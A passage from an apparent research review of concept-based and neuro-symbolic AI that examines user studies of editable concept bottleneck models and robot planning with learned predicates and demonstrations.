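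*Escaping Local Views* (2026) describes a team of agents that learns its concepts without labels. The researchers named each concept afterwards according to the input features that influenced it most. The unmodified team won every game. Forcing a single concept permanently on or off reduced the team's win rate by amounts that varied widely. Each win rate comes from only ten games, so small differences mean little.

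The choice of concepts also affects how much a correction can achieve. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents an algorithm that chooses the concepts that matter most for an agent's decisions. The researchers trained agents only briefly, so that they made mistakes, and then corrected some of their concept values. The algorithm led to 87% more reward than the best other selection method in a simple grid world and 40% more in a pole-balancing task, but only 4% more in Pong and 0.5% more in Boxing.

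*Boosting deep Reinforcement Learning using pretraining with Logical Options* (2026) uses logical rules only to guide an agent during pretraining. An ordinary neural network then plays without them. The researchers report that this keeps agents out of reward traps in Kangaroo and Seaquest. Playing without the rules saves computation, but it leaves no explicit rule for a person to delete if the agent later develops a different fault.

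### Known faults and reliable detectors

CLEVR-Hans contains deliberately planted faults, and the simulated users in its researchers' experiments always gave the right feedback. Steinmann and colleagues knew which colours were misleading, and Enouen and Galhotra tested their method on datasets with known faults. These experiments measure how well a method removes a fault once someone has identified it.

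Pong is the clearest case in which reading the concepts led researchers to discover an unknown fault. But the decision tree showed only that the agent followed the opponent's paddle. The researchers had to study the opponent's movements to find out why this worked, and change the game to show that it was a problem. In Kangaroo, the description of the game gave the intended goal, and anyone could see that the agent wasn't pursuing it, so the concepts were useful mainly for writing the new reward.

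Most of these corrections also relied on good detection. Stammer and colleagues deliberately used a detector that was almost perfect on CLEVR scenes. The corrected system's test accuracy was 91.3% with this detector and close to 100% when they replaced the detector's output with the true attributes, so most of the remaining errors probably came from detection.

SCoBots had even better information, because they read the objects' positions from the game's memory. Delfosse and colleagues (2024) also tested agents with 5% of the objects missing and the positions slightly wrong. The agents learned about as well as they did without these errors in every game except Kangaroo, but they used a neural network instead of the decision tree. Delfosse and colleagues also note that a list of objects can't describe the maze in Ms. Pac-Man.

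Exact positions also guaranteed that removing the opponent removed its influence. A neural detector that had to find a flickering ball might learn to estimate the ball's height from the opponent's paddle. The agent's concept "ball" would then depend on the opponent, even after "opponent" was deleted from the list. This would be a case of wrong grounding, which, according to Marconato and colleagues, researchers have so far studied relatively little in agents that learn from rewards.

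## Whether people decide better when they can see the concepts

In the experiments on bottleneck models and games, most corrections came from simulated users or from researchers working on their own systems. Ordinary users don't know the true concept values. They may overlook a mistake or not bother to correct it, and they may trust a wrong answer more because it comes with reasons. Testing the fourth premise, that people can use concepts to decide better or to correct the system, therefore requires experiments with people.

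### Emails and sparrows

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) is the most informative test so far, with 705 participants across two studies. In one, 363 people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 classified photographs of sparrows as Le Conte's or Savannah. Each person judged ten items without learning whether their answers were right, and the most accurate people received a bonus.

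The help came from a concept bottleneck model with six concepts, three for each answer. In an email, "time pressure" counted towards fraud and "reply request" towards legitimacy. For birds, a warm-coloured eyebrow counted towards a Le Conte's sparrow and a striped chest towards a Savannah sparrow. One group got no help, and a second saw only the model's label. A third also saw which concepts the model had detected, and a fourth could switch each concept on or off and see whether the label changed. The model classified eight of each person's ten items correctly. The table shows the percentage of items that people classified correctly.

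| Help | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 73 |
| Label | 81 | 79 |
| Label and concepts | 83 | 82 |
| Label and editable concepts | 83 | 83 |

On emails, all three kinds of help were significantly better than none, with no significant difference between them. On sparrows, only the two groups that saw concepts did significantly better than the unaided group, but the label-only group's 79% was not significantly different from any other group's result. So showing concepts did not significantly beat showing the label alone in either task. Someone who always accepted the model's label would have scored 80%, close to what all the groups with help achieved.

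Bogani and colleagues discarded 209 of the sparrow study's 551 recruits, mostly for failing attention checks, and most of those who failed were in the unaided group. The people who remained in that group were probably unusually attentive, which would make the help look less useful than it is. To fill the groups, the researchers stopped random assignment for the last 151 recruits, but the results were the same for the first 400 alone.

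### When the model is wrong

A good explanation should help people notice the model's mistakes. On emails that the model misclassified, people who saw the concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the label. This difference was barely statistically significant. People who could also edit the concepts did not do significantly better than the label-only group on these emails.

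The sparrows showed no such benefit. When the model was right, people with help scored 85% to 90%, compared with 74% for people without it. When the model was wrong, people without help did best. The published averages imply that they got roughly 69% of these birds right, compared with 60% for people who could edit the concepts, 55% for people who saw only the label, and 50% for people who saw the concepts. Each person saw only two such birds, and none of these differences was significant. Still, the figures give no reason to think that a list of detected features generally keeps people from following a wrong label.

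### People who never edited a concept

About a third of the people who could edit concepts never did (31 of 87 in the email study and 30 of 86 in the sparrow study). When Bogani and colleagues excluded them, the sparrow group's accuracy rose from 83% to 86%. This was significantly higher than the label-only group's accuracy, but only just (*p* = 0.049, with the usual threshold at 0.05).

Random assignment probably gave each group about the same share of careless people. Leaving out the people who never clicked probably removes many of them, but only from one group. The label-only group presumably had just as many careless people, and its interface gave no way to identify them. The 86% may therefore reflect both who chose to edit and how editing affected them.

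Bogani and colleagues reply that self-selection is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because the same exclusion brought no comparable improvement on emails. Their supplementary results weaken this reply. On sparrows, the exclusion raised the editing group's estimated odds of a correct answer (right answers per wrong one) from about 1.4 to 1.9 times those of the label-only group. On emails, it raised them from about 1.1 to 1.4 times. The email difference wasn't significant, but it was more than half as large as the one on sparrows. Diligence may also matter more for an unfamiliar bird than for an email.

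Comparing each person's answers with and without edits gives better evidence. People classified 88% of sparrows correctly when they edited at least one concept and 79% when they edited none. The difference remained in an analysis that included only people who edited at least once and allowed for differences between people and between pictures. It is therefore hard to explain by some people being more diligent than others, although people may have edited mostly when they could see the features clearly. On emails, accuracy was 82% with edits and 83% without.

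It is also unclear whether editing helped people resist the model's errors. Bogani and colleagues attribute the rise to 86% mainly to the sparrows the model misclassified, where accuracy rose from 60% to 65%. But these were only a fifth of the items, so they added about 1 percentage point, while the smaller rise on the other sparrows, from 89% to 91%, added about 1.6. People who edited did significantly better than the label-only group only on sparrows the model had classified correctly.

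### Why people gained less than simulations suggest

A simulated user with perfect knowledge would have gained far more. When the sparrow model's label predictor received the true values of all six concepts, it classified all 59 test images correctly. But people changed only 33% of the concepts that the model had got wrong, and even those who made any edits changed only about half. They changed just 5% of the correct values, so the main problem was uncorrected mistakes.

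Correcting the concepts could have improved the predictions on emails only slightly. The label predictor labelled about 93% of the test emails correctly with the true concept values and 92.3% with the detected ones, so most of its errors didn't come from wrongly detected concepts.

Bogani and colleagues suggest instead that concepts help most when people find the task difficult, can easily identify the concepts, and actively use the interface. The email concepts were vaguer, since two of the researchers agreed on only 74% of them when annotating the emails independently, compared with 90% for the sparrows. But the two tasks also differed in familiarity and in how much a correction could achieve, so we can't tell from two studies which of these differences mattered.

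### Trust and confidence

After the task, people rated eight statements about their trust in the model. Neither seeing nor editing concepts significantly changed the overall score. In both studies, people who had edited concepts agreed less than the label-only group with one statement, that the system could do better than a novice. This comparison again leaves out people who never edited. Compared with having no help, being able to edit concepts made people more confident about sparrows but didn't change their confidence about emails.

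Lower trust can be justified, as when a person has seen the model miss an obvious stripe, but it can also lead people to reject correct answers. When the model identified a sparrow correctly but got some features wrong, people who could only look at the concepts tended to follow its label less often as the number of wrong features grew, while people who could edit the concepts did not. The difference between the two groups was just significant, but neither trend was significant by itself.

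Trust ratings are a poor substitute for measuring decisions. *Clarity* (2026), a study of bottleneck explanations, found that people tended to trust more accurate models less. A measure that combined accuracy with the number and precision of the concepts predicted trust better.

### How many concepts people can check

Bogani and colleagues used only six concepts because of earlier findings about mental effort. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked 125 people to mark which concepts were present in a photograph. The participants then used scores calculated from their marks to guess which of four labels the model had given the photograph.

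| Concepts | Present concepts recognised | Median time per image | Model's label guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |

A comparison group saw ten example images for each label but no concepts. They guessed the model's label 60.0% of the time and took only 11.6 seconds per image, so the concepts offered little advantage for the extra work.

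Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using no more than 32 concepts. This limit mostly reflects participants' preferences, since 82% chose explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts and 6% chose 64. Recognition had already dropped considerably by 16 concepts, and the researchers didn't test it with more than 32. The standard bird bottleneck has 112 concepts, so checking one bird would take more than two minutes if each additional concept took as long as those between 8 and 32 did.

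### Clinicians, blackjack players and people learning games

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) reports two smaller studies with concept bottleneck models. In one, 104 people played blackjack with advice from a model that recognised card values as concepts. Seeing these concepts raised the accuracy of people's moves from 84.6% to 91.0% with a good model and from 78.1% to 81.4% with a poorer one. Over both models, the gain was significant in a one-sided test, which looks only for improvement (*p* = 0.042). A two-sided test would roughly double the *p*-value, putting it above the usual 0.05 threshold.

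Players who changed concept values agreed with the model more often than those who did not (86.7% vs. 77.1% of the time), but their moves were not significantly more accurate. Furby and colleagues take this as a sign of misplaced trust. Each group had only 13 people, and the players used sliders to change yes-or-no concepts, which may have confused them.

The other study asked 12 clinicians with expertise in dermatology to diagnose ten skin images each, using a model that classified about 70% of these images correctly. The clinicians agreed with the model's first answer 65.6% of the time when they changed concepts and 81.8% of the time when they didn't. Furby and colleagues conclude that changing concepts helped the clinicians trust the model about as much as its accuracy warranted. A simpler explanation is that the clinicians changed concepts when they already doubted the answer. The study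 had no group without concepts, so it can't show whether concepts improved diagnoses.

In both studies, people's changes often made the concept values more accurate but not the model's label. The same problem occurred in experiments with simulated users when the label predictor relied on something other than the concepts' meanings.

*State2Explanation* (Das, Chernova and Kim, 2023) tested whether concepts help people learn. Participants played a game, watched an expert program play with explanations, and then played again without help. In Connect 4, a typical explanation was that a move takes the centre and creates three in a row. People's scores improved more with these explanations than with no explanation, only the name of the move, or only its numerical value. In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, the full explanations didn't help. People improved only when the researchers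 both removed less urgent concepts and combined repeated steps into one explanation.

Each group had just 15 people. The explanations also came from a separate network that matched moves with suitable concepts, and the expert program did not use those concepts to choose its moves. The participants received useful coaching, but their improvement doesn't show that they understood how the program decided.

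### Rules, relations and programs

None of these studies tested what a neuro-symbolic system adds to a list of concepts. The people in Das and colleagues' study saw "three in a row", which describes a relation among pieces, as a phrase in a sentence, without a program that computed anything from it. The closest evidence comes from purely symbolic systems, which receive exact facts and have no neural network that could misread an image.

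In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020), people learned a disguised version of noughts and crosses with the help of rules that a program had discovered. One rule recommends a move that leaves the player with two pairs and the opponent with none, where a pair is two marks in a line whose third square is empty. People who saw short rules that were easy to apply played better than people who learned by themselves. Rules that were too complex, or took too many steps to apply, left people worse off than having no explanation, so a program that is readable and correct can still do harm. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) reports that people also learned better when the concepts became gradually more complex.

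Simplifying the rules may help people decide better. In *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations* (Saribatur, Langer and Schmid, 2026), 99 people learned to classify flowers, mushrooms and cacti from examples explained by logical rules. Replacing "grows in water" with "grows in water or mud", when both had the same consequence, made people more accurate on new examples. When the explanations also left out irrelevant details, people answered faster than with the full explanations. But "water or mud" gives more information than "water", so the gain in accuracy may not be due to simplicity. Every group received some explanation, so the experiment doesn't show how much the rules helped.

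A limited search of the literature found no user study of a complete neuro-symbolic concept learner. *The Illusion of Competence* (2024) comes close, since it showed participants a system's answers to questions about CLEVR-style scenes, but a neural network wrote the explanations and there was no program to inspect. It is therefore still unknown if people can tell from an execution trace whether a wrong answer came from the concept "cube", the relation "left of" or a misread question. The designers of NS-CL could do this, but they knew the system and its 13 operations.

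## Concepts in planning and robot control

The last of the five premises is that the same concepts can be used to specify the goals, conditions and effects of actions. This works only if the concepts correctly describe the scene in front of the robot and the robot's movements change the scene as predicted.

### Actions as concepts

Mao and colleagues represent an action in the same form as "orange" or "left of", but its program has three parts:

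$$\textbf{put-left-of} = \langle \{x, y\},\ \{\textit{pre} = \text{holding}(x),\ \textit{post} = \text{left-of}(x, y),\ \textit{controller} = \text{PUT-LEFT-OF}\},\ \{\text{PUT-LEFT-OF}\} \rangle$$

The precondition, *pre*, must be true before the robot may start the action. The postcondition, *post*, is the action's effect and must be true at the end. The controller turns what the robot senses into motor commands. The precondition and postcondition consist of other concepts, so the robot needs no special detector for a successful "put left of". It can check the result with the same LEFT-OF concept used to answer questions about pictures.

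The concept covers every sequence of movements that brings the held object to the left of the other one. Someone who reads it learns what the action achieves but not how the arm will move. The conditions also don't rule out side effects they don't mention. If the arm knocks over a glass on the way, left-of(*x*, *y*) is still true.

A planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from the current situation to a goal. It takes as input the predicates that are currently true and the preconditions and effects of the available actions, rather than images. Many roboticists write these descriptions in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, because ready-made planners accept it.

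### From an instruction to a movement

Mao and colleagues give the example instruction "put the orange object left of the bottle." Suppose the table holds an orange mug, a bottle and a red bowl, and the mug is to the right of the bottle. The scores and the "pick up" action below are invented.

1. A parser translates the instruction into orange(*x*) and bottle(*y*) and put-left-of(*x*, *y*).
2. The concept "orange" scores 0.94 for the mug, 0.03 for the bottle and 0.21 for the bowl. The concept "bottle" scores 0.97 for the bottle and close to 0 for the rest. So *x* is the mug and *y* is the bottle.
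3. The robot evaluates the other predicates. Its hand is empty, it isn't holding the mug, and left-of(mug, bottle) has a probability of only 0.04. The goal is to make left-of(mug, bottle) true.
4. The planner searches for a sequence of actions that achieves this.
5. The controllers carry out the actions, and the robot checks the effect of each one.

The planner knows two actions:

| Action | True before | True afterwards | False afterwards |
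|---|---|---|---|
| pick-up(*x*) | hand-empty | holding(*x*) | hand-empty |
| put-left-of(*x*, *y*) | holding(*x*) | left-of(*x*, *y*), hand-empty | holding(*x*) |

The planner can work backwards from the goal, left-of(mug, bottle). Only put-left-of(mug, bottle) achieves this goal, and it requires holding(mug). Only pick-up(mug) produces holding(mug), and it requires an empty hand, which the robot has. The plan is therefore to pick up the mug and then put it left of the bottle.

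Suppose the gripper closes just beside the mug, but the detector for "holding" responds to any closed gripper and gives holding(mug) a score of 0.9. The robot moves its empty hand to the left of the bottle and opens it. If LEFT-OF works, the robot detects that the mug hasn't moved and makes a new plan, which starts with another grasp and may fail in the same way. Both plans are valid because every precondition holds in the robot's description of the scene, but that description is wrong about holding(mug).

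A wrong score for the goal itself can be worse. If left-of(mug, bottle) scores 0.8 at the start, the goal already seems true. The shortest valid plan then contains no actions, so the robot does nothing and reports success.

Every action in a plan adds predicates to check, so small detection errors add up in longer plans, as they do across the 27 conditions of a Sudoku board.

### Visual concepts on a robot

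A robot can take its concepts from a system that learned them from pictures. Mao and colleagues describe two early examples. Kalithasan and colleagues (2023) transferred visual concepts, learned as in NS-CL, directly to manipulation, so the robot had to learn only the movements, which it did by reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues used large pretrained vision-language models to recognise objects' properties, and used the structure of the instruction to combine recognition with movement. According to Mao and colleagues, this took less data than the usual fine-tuning of a pretrained model on robot tasks, and worked better on unfamiliar objects and tasks.

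Their article gives no figures for either system. LEFT's good result at packing objects can't substitute for the missing figures, because LEFT learned its concepts for that task from scratch.

A visual concept that is correct in images can still cause a robot to make mistakes. In CLEVR, the camera's viewing direction determines what counts as "left". If a robot arm stands on the far side of the table, facing the camera, its left is the camera's right. A controller that learned "left" from the arm's viewpoint would place a mug on the wrong side of a bottle when the instruction uses the camera's "left". The arm can also block the camera's view of the objects, which never happens in CLEVR.

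A robot needs some concepts that questions about pictures don't teach. Nothing in CLEVR shows whether a gripper has a firm hold on an object, whether a cup is full, or whether a drawer is locked. So researchers have also developed systems that learn predicates from the robot's own tasks.

### Learning predicates together with action models

PDSketch, a 2022 system by Mao and others, divides this work between a programmer and neural networks. The programmer writes an outline of each action, including which objects and features it can affect. For example, the outline of "paint" might state that the action changes only the painted object's colour, and that the new colour depends on the brush. Neural networks then learn from recorded actions to recognise colours and predict the resulting colour. The outline reduces the amount to be learned and helps the planner search by ruling out effects that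 the action can't have, but someone has to know the outline in advance.

VisualPredicator, published in 2024, uses a vision-language model to propose predicates for planning. Each predicate is a short Python program that can query the model about an image, for example to check whether a cup contains coffee. The robot tries out actions, and the system keeps the predicates that help predict when an action will succeed. In five simulated robot domains, it generalised better to new tasks than both hierarchical reinforcement learning and a vision-language model planning by itself. The predicates have readable names, but a name like "cup filled" is accurate only if the model's answer is correct.

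In *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026), the action rules are given in PDDL. A vision-language model explores a simulated household and records its initial state as predicates. A language model then generates a plan, but the rules block any action whose preconditions don't hold at that point. A search procedure compares alternative plans. Using this method, open models of 4 to 27 billion parameters substantially outperformed larger models that chose actions directly from images, and they needed fewer observations.

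With these rules, the model doesn't have to work out at every step which actions are possible. But the rules can't correct an error in the initial state. If the model records a closed fridge as open, the rules will allow the robot to take out the milk and will reject the action that would open the door.

### Learning symbols and skills from demonstrations

In imitation learning, a person shows the robot what to do instead of writing the rules, and the robot learns to reproduce the movements. This works well for short skills, but learning to place a pot on the stove and to turn on the heat doesn't teach a robot which to do first.

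Keller, Tanneberg and Peters (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning*, extract both the predicates and the skills from demonstrations of whole tasks. Their system first collects relations that stay constant for a moment, such as the position of a cup relative to a tray. It groups similar values into clusters, and each cluster becomes a candidate predicate. Of these candidates, it chooses the set *P* that maximises

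$$\sum_{\tau} |\psi(P, \tau)| \;-\; \alpha\, |\Sigma(P)|$$

Here $|\psi(P, \tau)|$ is the number of different situations into which the predicates divide the demonstration *τ*, $|\Sigma(P)|$ is the number of separate actions they require, and *α* sets the balance between the two. More situations mean shorter and simpler skills, but each additional action needs its own skill, which has fewer examples to learn from.

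Suppose there are ten demonstrations and *α* is 5. A predicate for "cup on tray" might add one situation to each demonstration and require one more action, which changes the total by 10 − 5 = 5. A predicate for one exact spot on the tray would also require one more action but add a situation to only one demonstration, which changes the total by 1 − 5 = −4, so the system keeps the general predicate and drops the specific one.

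The system also rejects predicates if the learned rules allow a shorter plan than the one in the demonstration, because the demonstrator presumably had a reason for the extra steps that the rules don't capture.

Keller and colleagues tested the system on a simulated arm that painted blocks, poured tea and built bridges. With 300 demonstrations, it had a high success rate in all three tasks, including those with new goals or more objects than in training. When they replaced the planner with a neural network that chose the next skill, the robot could no longer handle new goals or additional objects. The evidence that the predicates are readable is only illustrative. To interpret a predicate, the researchers overlaid images of situations in which it was true, then named it, for example, "lid next to box".

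#### Five demonstrations of a skill

*Few-Shot Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning for Long-Horizon Planning and Acting* (Lorang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses far fewer demonstrations, each of a single skill, but more help from people. A person labels each skill and compares photographs to decide which situations are the same. The result is a graph whose points are situations and whose arrows are skills. A logic solver then looks for the simplest set of predicates and action rules that would produce exactly this graph.

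The rules also make the skills easier to learn. If an action changes only one cube and one platform, its controller receives only their positions relative to the gripper. The controller doesn't have to learn that the other objects are irrelevant, and it can work elsewhere on the table as long as the relative positions are similar.

One of the tests was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs between pegs, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. A simulated robot arm had to do this with cubes. Three systems without symbolic planning failed completely, even after 500 demonstrations of the full puzzle. The neuro-symbolic system solved it reliably, failing only when a movement went wrong. For stacking cubes, five demonstrations were enough for a success rate near 100%. Loading pallets with a simulated forklift, whose steering makes it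 hard to insert the forks, took about 30 demonstrations.

The robot also attempted larger versions of the puzzle, with up to seven cubes and five pegs, after seeing only the smallest. With five demonstrations, it had limited success even on the smallest version. After five more demonstrations of the step that had caused trouble, reaching the place to put down the cube, it outperformed a system trained on 30 full demonstrations. Separate skills are useful because a person can improve one without changing the plan.

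These results depend on favourable conditions. A script generated the demonstrations, and the robot received the objects' positions as slightly noisy numbers, so it didn't have to recognise anything in an image. The solver assumes a complete graph without errors, and it took about a day to find the rules for the kitchen task.

#### A real forklift

In *Build on Priors* (Lorang, Huemer and colleagues, 2026), a vision-language model takes over most of the human work. It compares the photographs to determine which situations are the same, picks the name of each skill from a short list, and passes uncertain cases to a person. The system needs one to 30 demonstrations per skill. It gets more training data by adapting a recorded movement to other objects in the scene.

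The researchers used the method on an industrial forklift and a robot arm. After ten demonstrations of its basic skills and one more of a new skill, the forklift loaded two pallets from the ground and unloaded them onto a truck. Much of what the forklift needed was in place before the demonstrations, including a trained pallet detector, laser scanning, satellite positioning, and controllers that could align the forks with a pallet.

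The forklift system's published procedure can record an action's effects as true when they aren't. In the system by Keller and colleagues, a skill keeps running until the predicates in its effect become true. In the forklift system, a neural network predicts from the last 50 observations whether the movement is finished, and the program then records the effects as true. If the forks miss the pallet but the network predicts that loading is complete, the plan continues as if the pallet were loaded.

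### Whether people need to recognise the predicates

The solver in the 2025 system knows nothing about cubes or pegs, so it gives its predicates names such as $p_1$ and $p_2$. The researchers worked out afterwards what they meant. For moving cube $x_2$ from $x_3$ to $x_1$ in the Tower of Hanoi, the learned preconditions are:

| Learned precondition | Researchers' interpretation |
|---|---|
| $p_1(x_1, x_1)$ | nothing is on $x_1$ |
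| $p_1(x_2, x_2)$ | nothing is on $x_2$ |
| $p_1(x_2, x_3)$ | $x_2$ is on $x_3$ |
| $p_2(x_1, x_2)$ | $x_1$ is larger than $x_2$ |

The predicate $p_1$ means "on" when its two arguments differ and "clear" when they are the same. Nothing can be on top of itself, so the solver could give the same-argument case a second meaning and save a predicate. The planner solves the puzzle with this predicate, although no person would define a word this way.

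A predicate used for planning has to help predict which actions are possible and what they change, but it doesn't have to be one that people would recognise. According to Lorang and colleagues, Konidaris and others established in 2018 that symbols for the preconditions and effects of a robot's skills are necessary and sufficient for planning with them. The best symbol for a grasp might stand for all the hand positions from which the robot's gripper usually succeeds, and English has no word for that. A familiar concept can also be too coarse for planning. "The cup is on the tray" may be true of a cup so close to the edge that it will fall when the robot lifts the tray.

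People need to recognise a predicate to state a goal with it, check a plan before the robot moves, or correct a value. In the forklift system, a user normally sets a goal by choosing a photograph of the desired situation, which requires no knowledge of the predicates. If no photograph fits, the user has to build the goal from the learned predicates and so has to understand them.

Naming predicates afterwards is a reasonable compromise, but the names can be wrong. For the kitchen task, the researchers interpreted one precondition of "move" as requiring the moved object to be "greater" than the object beneath it. This made sense for cubes of different sizes, but it's hard to see what it means for bread on a table. Similarly, Keller and colleagues chose names that describe the situations they looked at. Their predicate for a cup on a tray is true whenever the cup's position relative to the tray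 is close enough to those in the demonstrations, so a cup held just above the tray might count as being on it, while one in an unusual corner might not.

A better test would be to show people new scenes, ask whether the named predicate is true, and compare their answers with the system's. Neither of the two 2025 papers reports such a test. Without it, a name chosen afterwards is a guess about the predicate's grounding, and it can fail in the same way as concepts with reasoning shortcuts.

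### Correcting a robot's decision

In *ConceptTree*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) start with concepts that people can read and directly test what happens when someone edits one. Their robot arm performs household tasks, such as heating bread, by choosing from a list of ready-made skills, such as "open the microwave". ConceptTree scores between 11 and 21 concepts in the camera image, and a decision tree then compares some of these scores with thresholds to choose a skill.

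A language model proposed the concepts, and the researchers removed those that were ambiguous or not visible. GPT-5.1 marked each remaining concept as present or absent in the training images, which came from only five demonstrations per task. Replacing GPT-5.1's labels with CLIP's similarity scores made the decisions much worse and the trees larger. This agrees with the finding that CLIP's annotations are often unreliable.

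The main measure is the completion rate, the percentage of a task's steps that the system gets right before its first wrong choice. The table gives it for three methods. The linear predictor uses the same concepts as ConceptTree but replaces the tree with learned weights. All the methods also received information from the previous step.

| Task | Steps | Vision-language model alone | Linear predictor | ConceptTree |
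|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putting away fruit and snacks | 9 | 43 | 100 | 95 |
| Heating bread | 7 | 68 | 80 | 85 |
| Preparing iced cola | 9 | 20 | 87 | 95 |
| Brewing coffee | 11 | 5 | 18 | 37 |

The tree did better than the linear predictor on the three harder tasks. Its explanations are also shorter, since a decision depends on three to six comparisons on average, while the linear predictor has 15 to 19 weights for each skill.

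These figures measure the methods' decisions, not how often the robot finished its task. Whenever a method chose the wrong skill, the researchers recorded the error and had the robot carry out the right one. The skills can also fail. If each succeeded 90% of the time, a robot that always chose correctly would finish the seven steps of heating bread in 48% of attempts. Because each task has one fixed sequence, a method that followed a written list of the steps would have a completion rate of 100%. The experiment therefore tests whether a system can tell from images how far a task has progressed, which is harder than following a list but easier than planning.

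#### What the decision tree relies on

Information from the previous step raised ConceptTree's completion rate for the bread from 36% to 85%, probably because it shows whether the bread has been heated. After putting the bread into the microwave and closing the door, the robot must switch the microwave on and then open it again. The image looks much the same before and after heating, and the list of concepts doesn't include "heated". The tree can use the previous values to distinguish the two situations, because one step earlier the door was open in the first case and closed in the second.

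This is a good way to follow a fixed sequence, but "the door was already closed" is only a substitute for "the bread has been heated". If the switch didn't work, the robot would still open the door and serve cold bread. The decision would be wrong even if every concept on the path were correct, because none of them represents whether the bread has been heated.

#### Four edited decisions

Wen and colleagues show one correction for each task. In the bread example, the robot should have closed the microwave but chose to open it. The concept "bread inside microwave" had a score of 0.555, just below the tree's threshold of 0.578. When the researchers set the score to 1, the tree selected the right skill.

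The example shows that a person can trace a wrong decision to a single comparison and change it without retraining. But the concept's score was already above one half, so by the usual standard the detector had correctly recognised the bread. The threshold was just as much at fault. In the snack example, the threshold for "cabinet door open" was 0.29, so a score of 0.35 would count as open, although it would normally mean that the door is probably closed.

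Thresholds of this kind also allow leakage, as in the example of the crows and ravens. Training may encourage this, because it rewards both correct concepts and scores from which a simple classifier can predict the right skill. In a further experiment that allowed deeper trees, increasing the weight of this second reward from 0 to 1 raised the completion rate for coffee from 44% to 80% but lowered the rate for cola from 90% to 75%. Wen and colleagues suggest that a large weight can distort the concepts. A higher completion rate therefore doesn't mean that the concepts have become more accurate.

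The method finds the concept to edit by comparing the wrong path through the tree with the nearest path that leads to the right skill, and picking the test at which the two paths split. Someone therefore has to know the right skill already, and could simply tell the robot to carry it out. The edit is more useful for diagnosis, because it shows a developer which detector or threshold to improve.

Wen and colleagues made the four edits themselves and present them as case studies. They don't report how often a single edit is enough, and it may not be, since the tree may branch wrongly again further down. These case studies are stronger evidence than a readable plan that nobody has tried to change, but much weaker evidence than a success rate for corrections by a robot's users.

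### Compared with end-to-end policies

The main alternative to these systems is a vision-language-action model. It produces movements from camera images and an instruction, without a separate list of predicates or a plan.

Lorang and colleagues give three reasons not to use such models for jobs like driving a forklift. Pretraining takes hundreds of thousands to millions of recorded movements, and each new task typically takes hundreds more. The models produce no plan that an operator could inspect or override. They also have difficulty combining known skills in an order that wasn't in their training data, whereas a planner can use any order its rules allow, provided the rules are correct.

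*The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest support for the argument about new combinations. It compares π0, an end-to-end model, with a system that combines symbolic planning and learned movements, again on the Tower of Hanoi. With three blocks, the neuro-symbolic system succeeded in 95% of attempts and the best end-to-end model in 34%, according to Tufts University's *New AI Models Could Slash Energy Use While Dramatically Improving Performance*. With four blocks, which neither approach had seen in training, the neuro-symbolic system succeeded in 78% of attempts and both versions of the end-to-end model always failed. Marcus's *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* quotes these results as support for hybrid systems, which he has long advocated. Duggan and colleagues also report that adapting the end-to-end model to the task took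 nearly a hundred times as much energy as training the neuro-symbolic system.

The Tower of Hanoi suits a planner unusually well because it has few objects and exact rules about which moves are allowed. Clearing a cluttered kitchen has neither advantage. The result shows that planning helps on tasks with this structure, but it doesn't show how many real tasks have it.

End-to-end models have also become much better at long tasks. *PRICE the Action Chunks* (2026) trains one further by trial and error, working out which parts of a movement contributed to success. This raised the average success rate on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated manipulation tasks, from 48.9% to 99.0%, and the rate on its long tasks from 17.3% to 97.6%. On six tasks from another benchmark, RoboTwin 2.0, the success rate rose from 31.9% to 90.0%. A task's length is therefore no longer enough reason to expect an end-to-end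 model to fail, at least if the model can train in a simulator.

These scores are consistent with the Tower of Hanoi results, because a robot can succeed at a long task it has practised without being able to work out a new sequence from rules. The four-block puzzle tests the ability to work out new sequences, as do the experiments by Keller and colleagues with new goals and more objects. But the end-to-end model in the Hanoi comparison was π0, which has a successor, and nobody seems to have repeated the test with a model trained like the one in *PRICE the Action Chunks*.

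The argument about data is somewhat weaker for newer end-to-end models. For its real-world tests, *SkipVLA* (2026) adapted two of them, π0.5 and MolmoAct2, with 50 demonstrations per task rather than hundreds. Forklifts are a harder case because the pretraining recordings don't include them. For such machines, a system that needs at most 30 demonstrations per skill still has a practical advantage.

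#### Combining the two

Many researchers now use an end-to-end model as one part of a structured system. In *SkipVLA*, a classical planner takes over some of the model's steps. On three real pick-and-place tasks with 20 attempts each, this made both π0.5 and MolmoAct2 faster and more successful. In successful attempts, energy use fell by an average of 29% for π0.5 and 52% for MolmoAct2. These gains come from using the large model less often, so they don't depend on people being able to read the plan.

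Other combinations use symbols to keep track of a task. In *Towards Neuro-Symbolic Procedural Reasoning for Long-Horizon Vision-Language-Action Manipulation*, Chavan, Shi and colleagues (2026) still describe end-to-end models as brittle in long procedures where the robot has to remember what it has done and choose between branches. They add an explicit graph of the steps and a memory of completed actions, and study the combination on clearing a workspace and handling surgical instruments. Such a memory could record that the microwave has been switched on, which ConceptTree has to infer from the door, but the record is only correct if the robot also checks that the switch worked.

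It may also be possible to find concepts inside an end-to-end model. Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, examined the hidden layers of OpenVLA, an open end-to-end model, for information about objects' properties, their relations and the state of the current action. They want to pass this information to a symbolic system that monitors the robot and could give a warning when the model's internal state doesn't match the plan. But as with the concept activation vector for stripes, reading "holding the mug" from a layer doesn't show that the model uses this information to move the robot. To show that, one would have to change the layer's activity from "holding" to "not holding" and see whether the arm reaches for the mug again.
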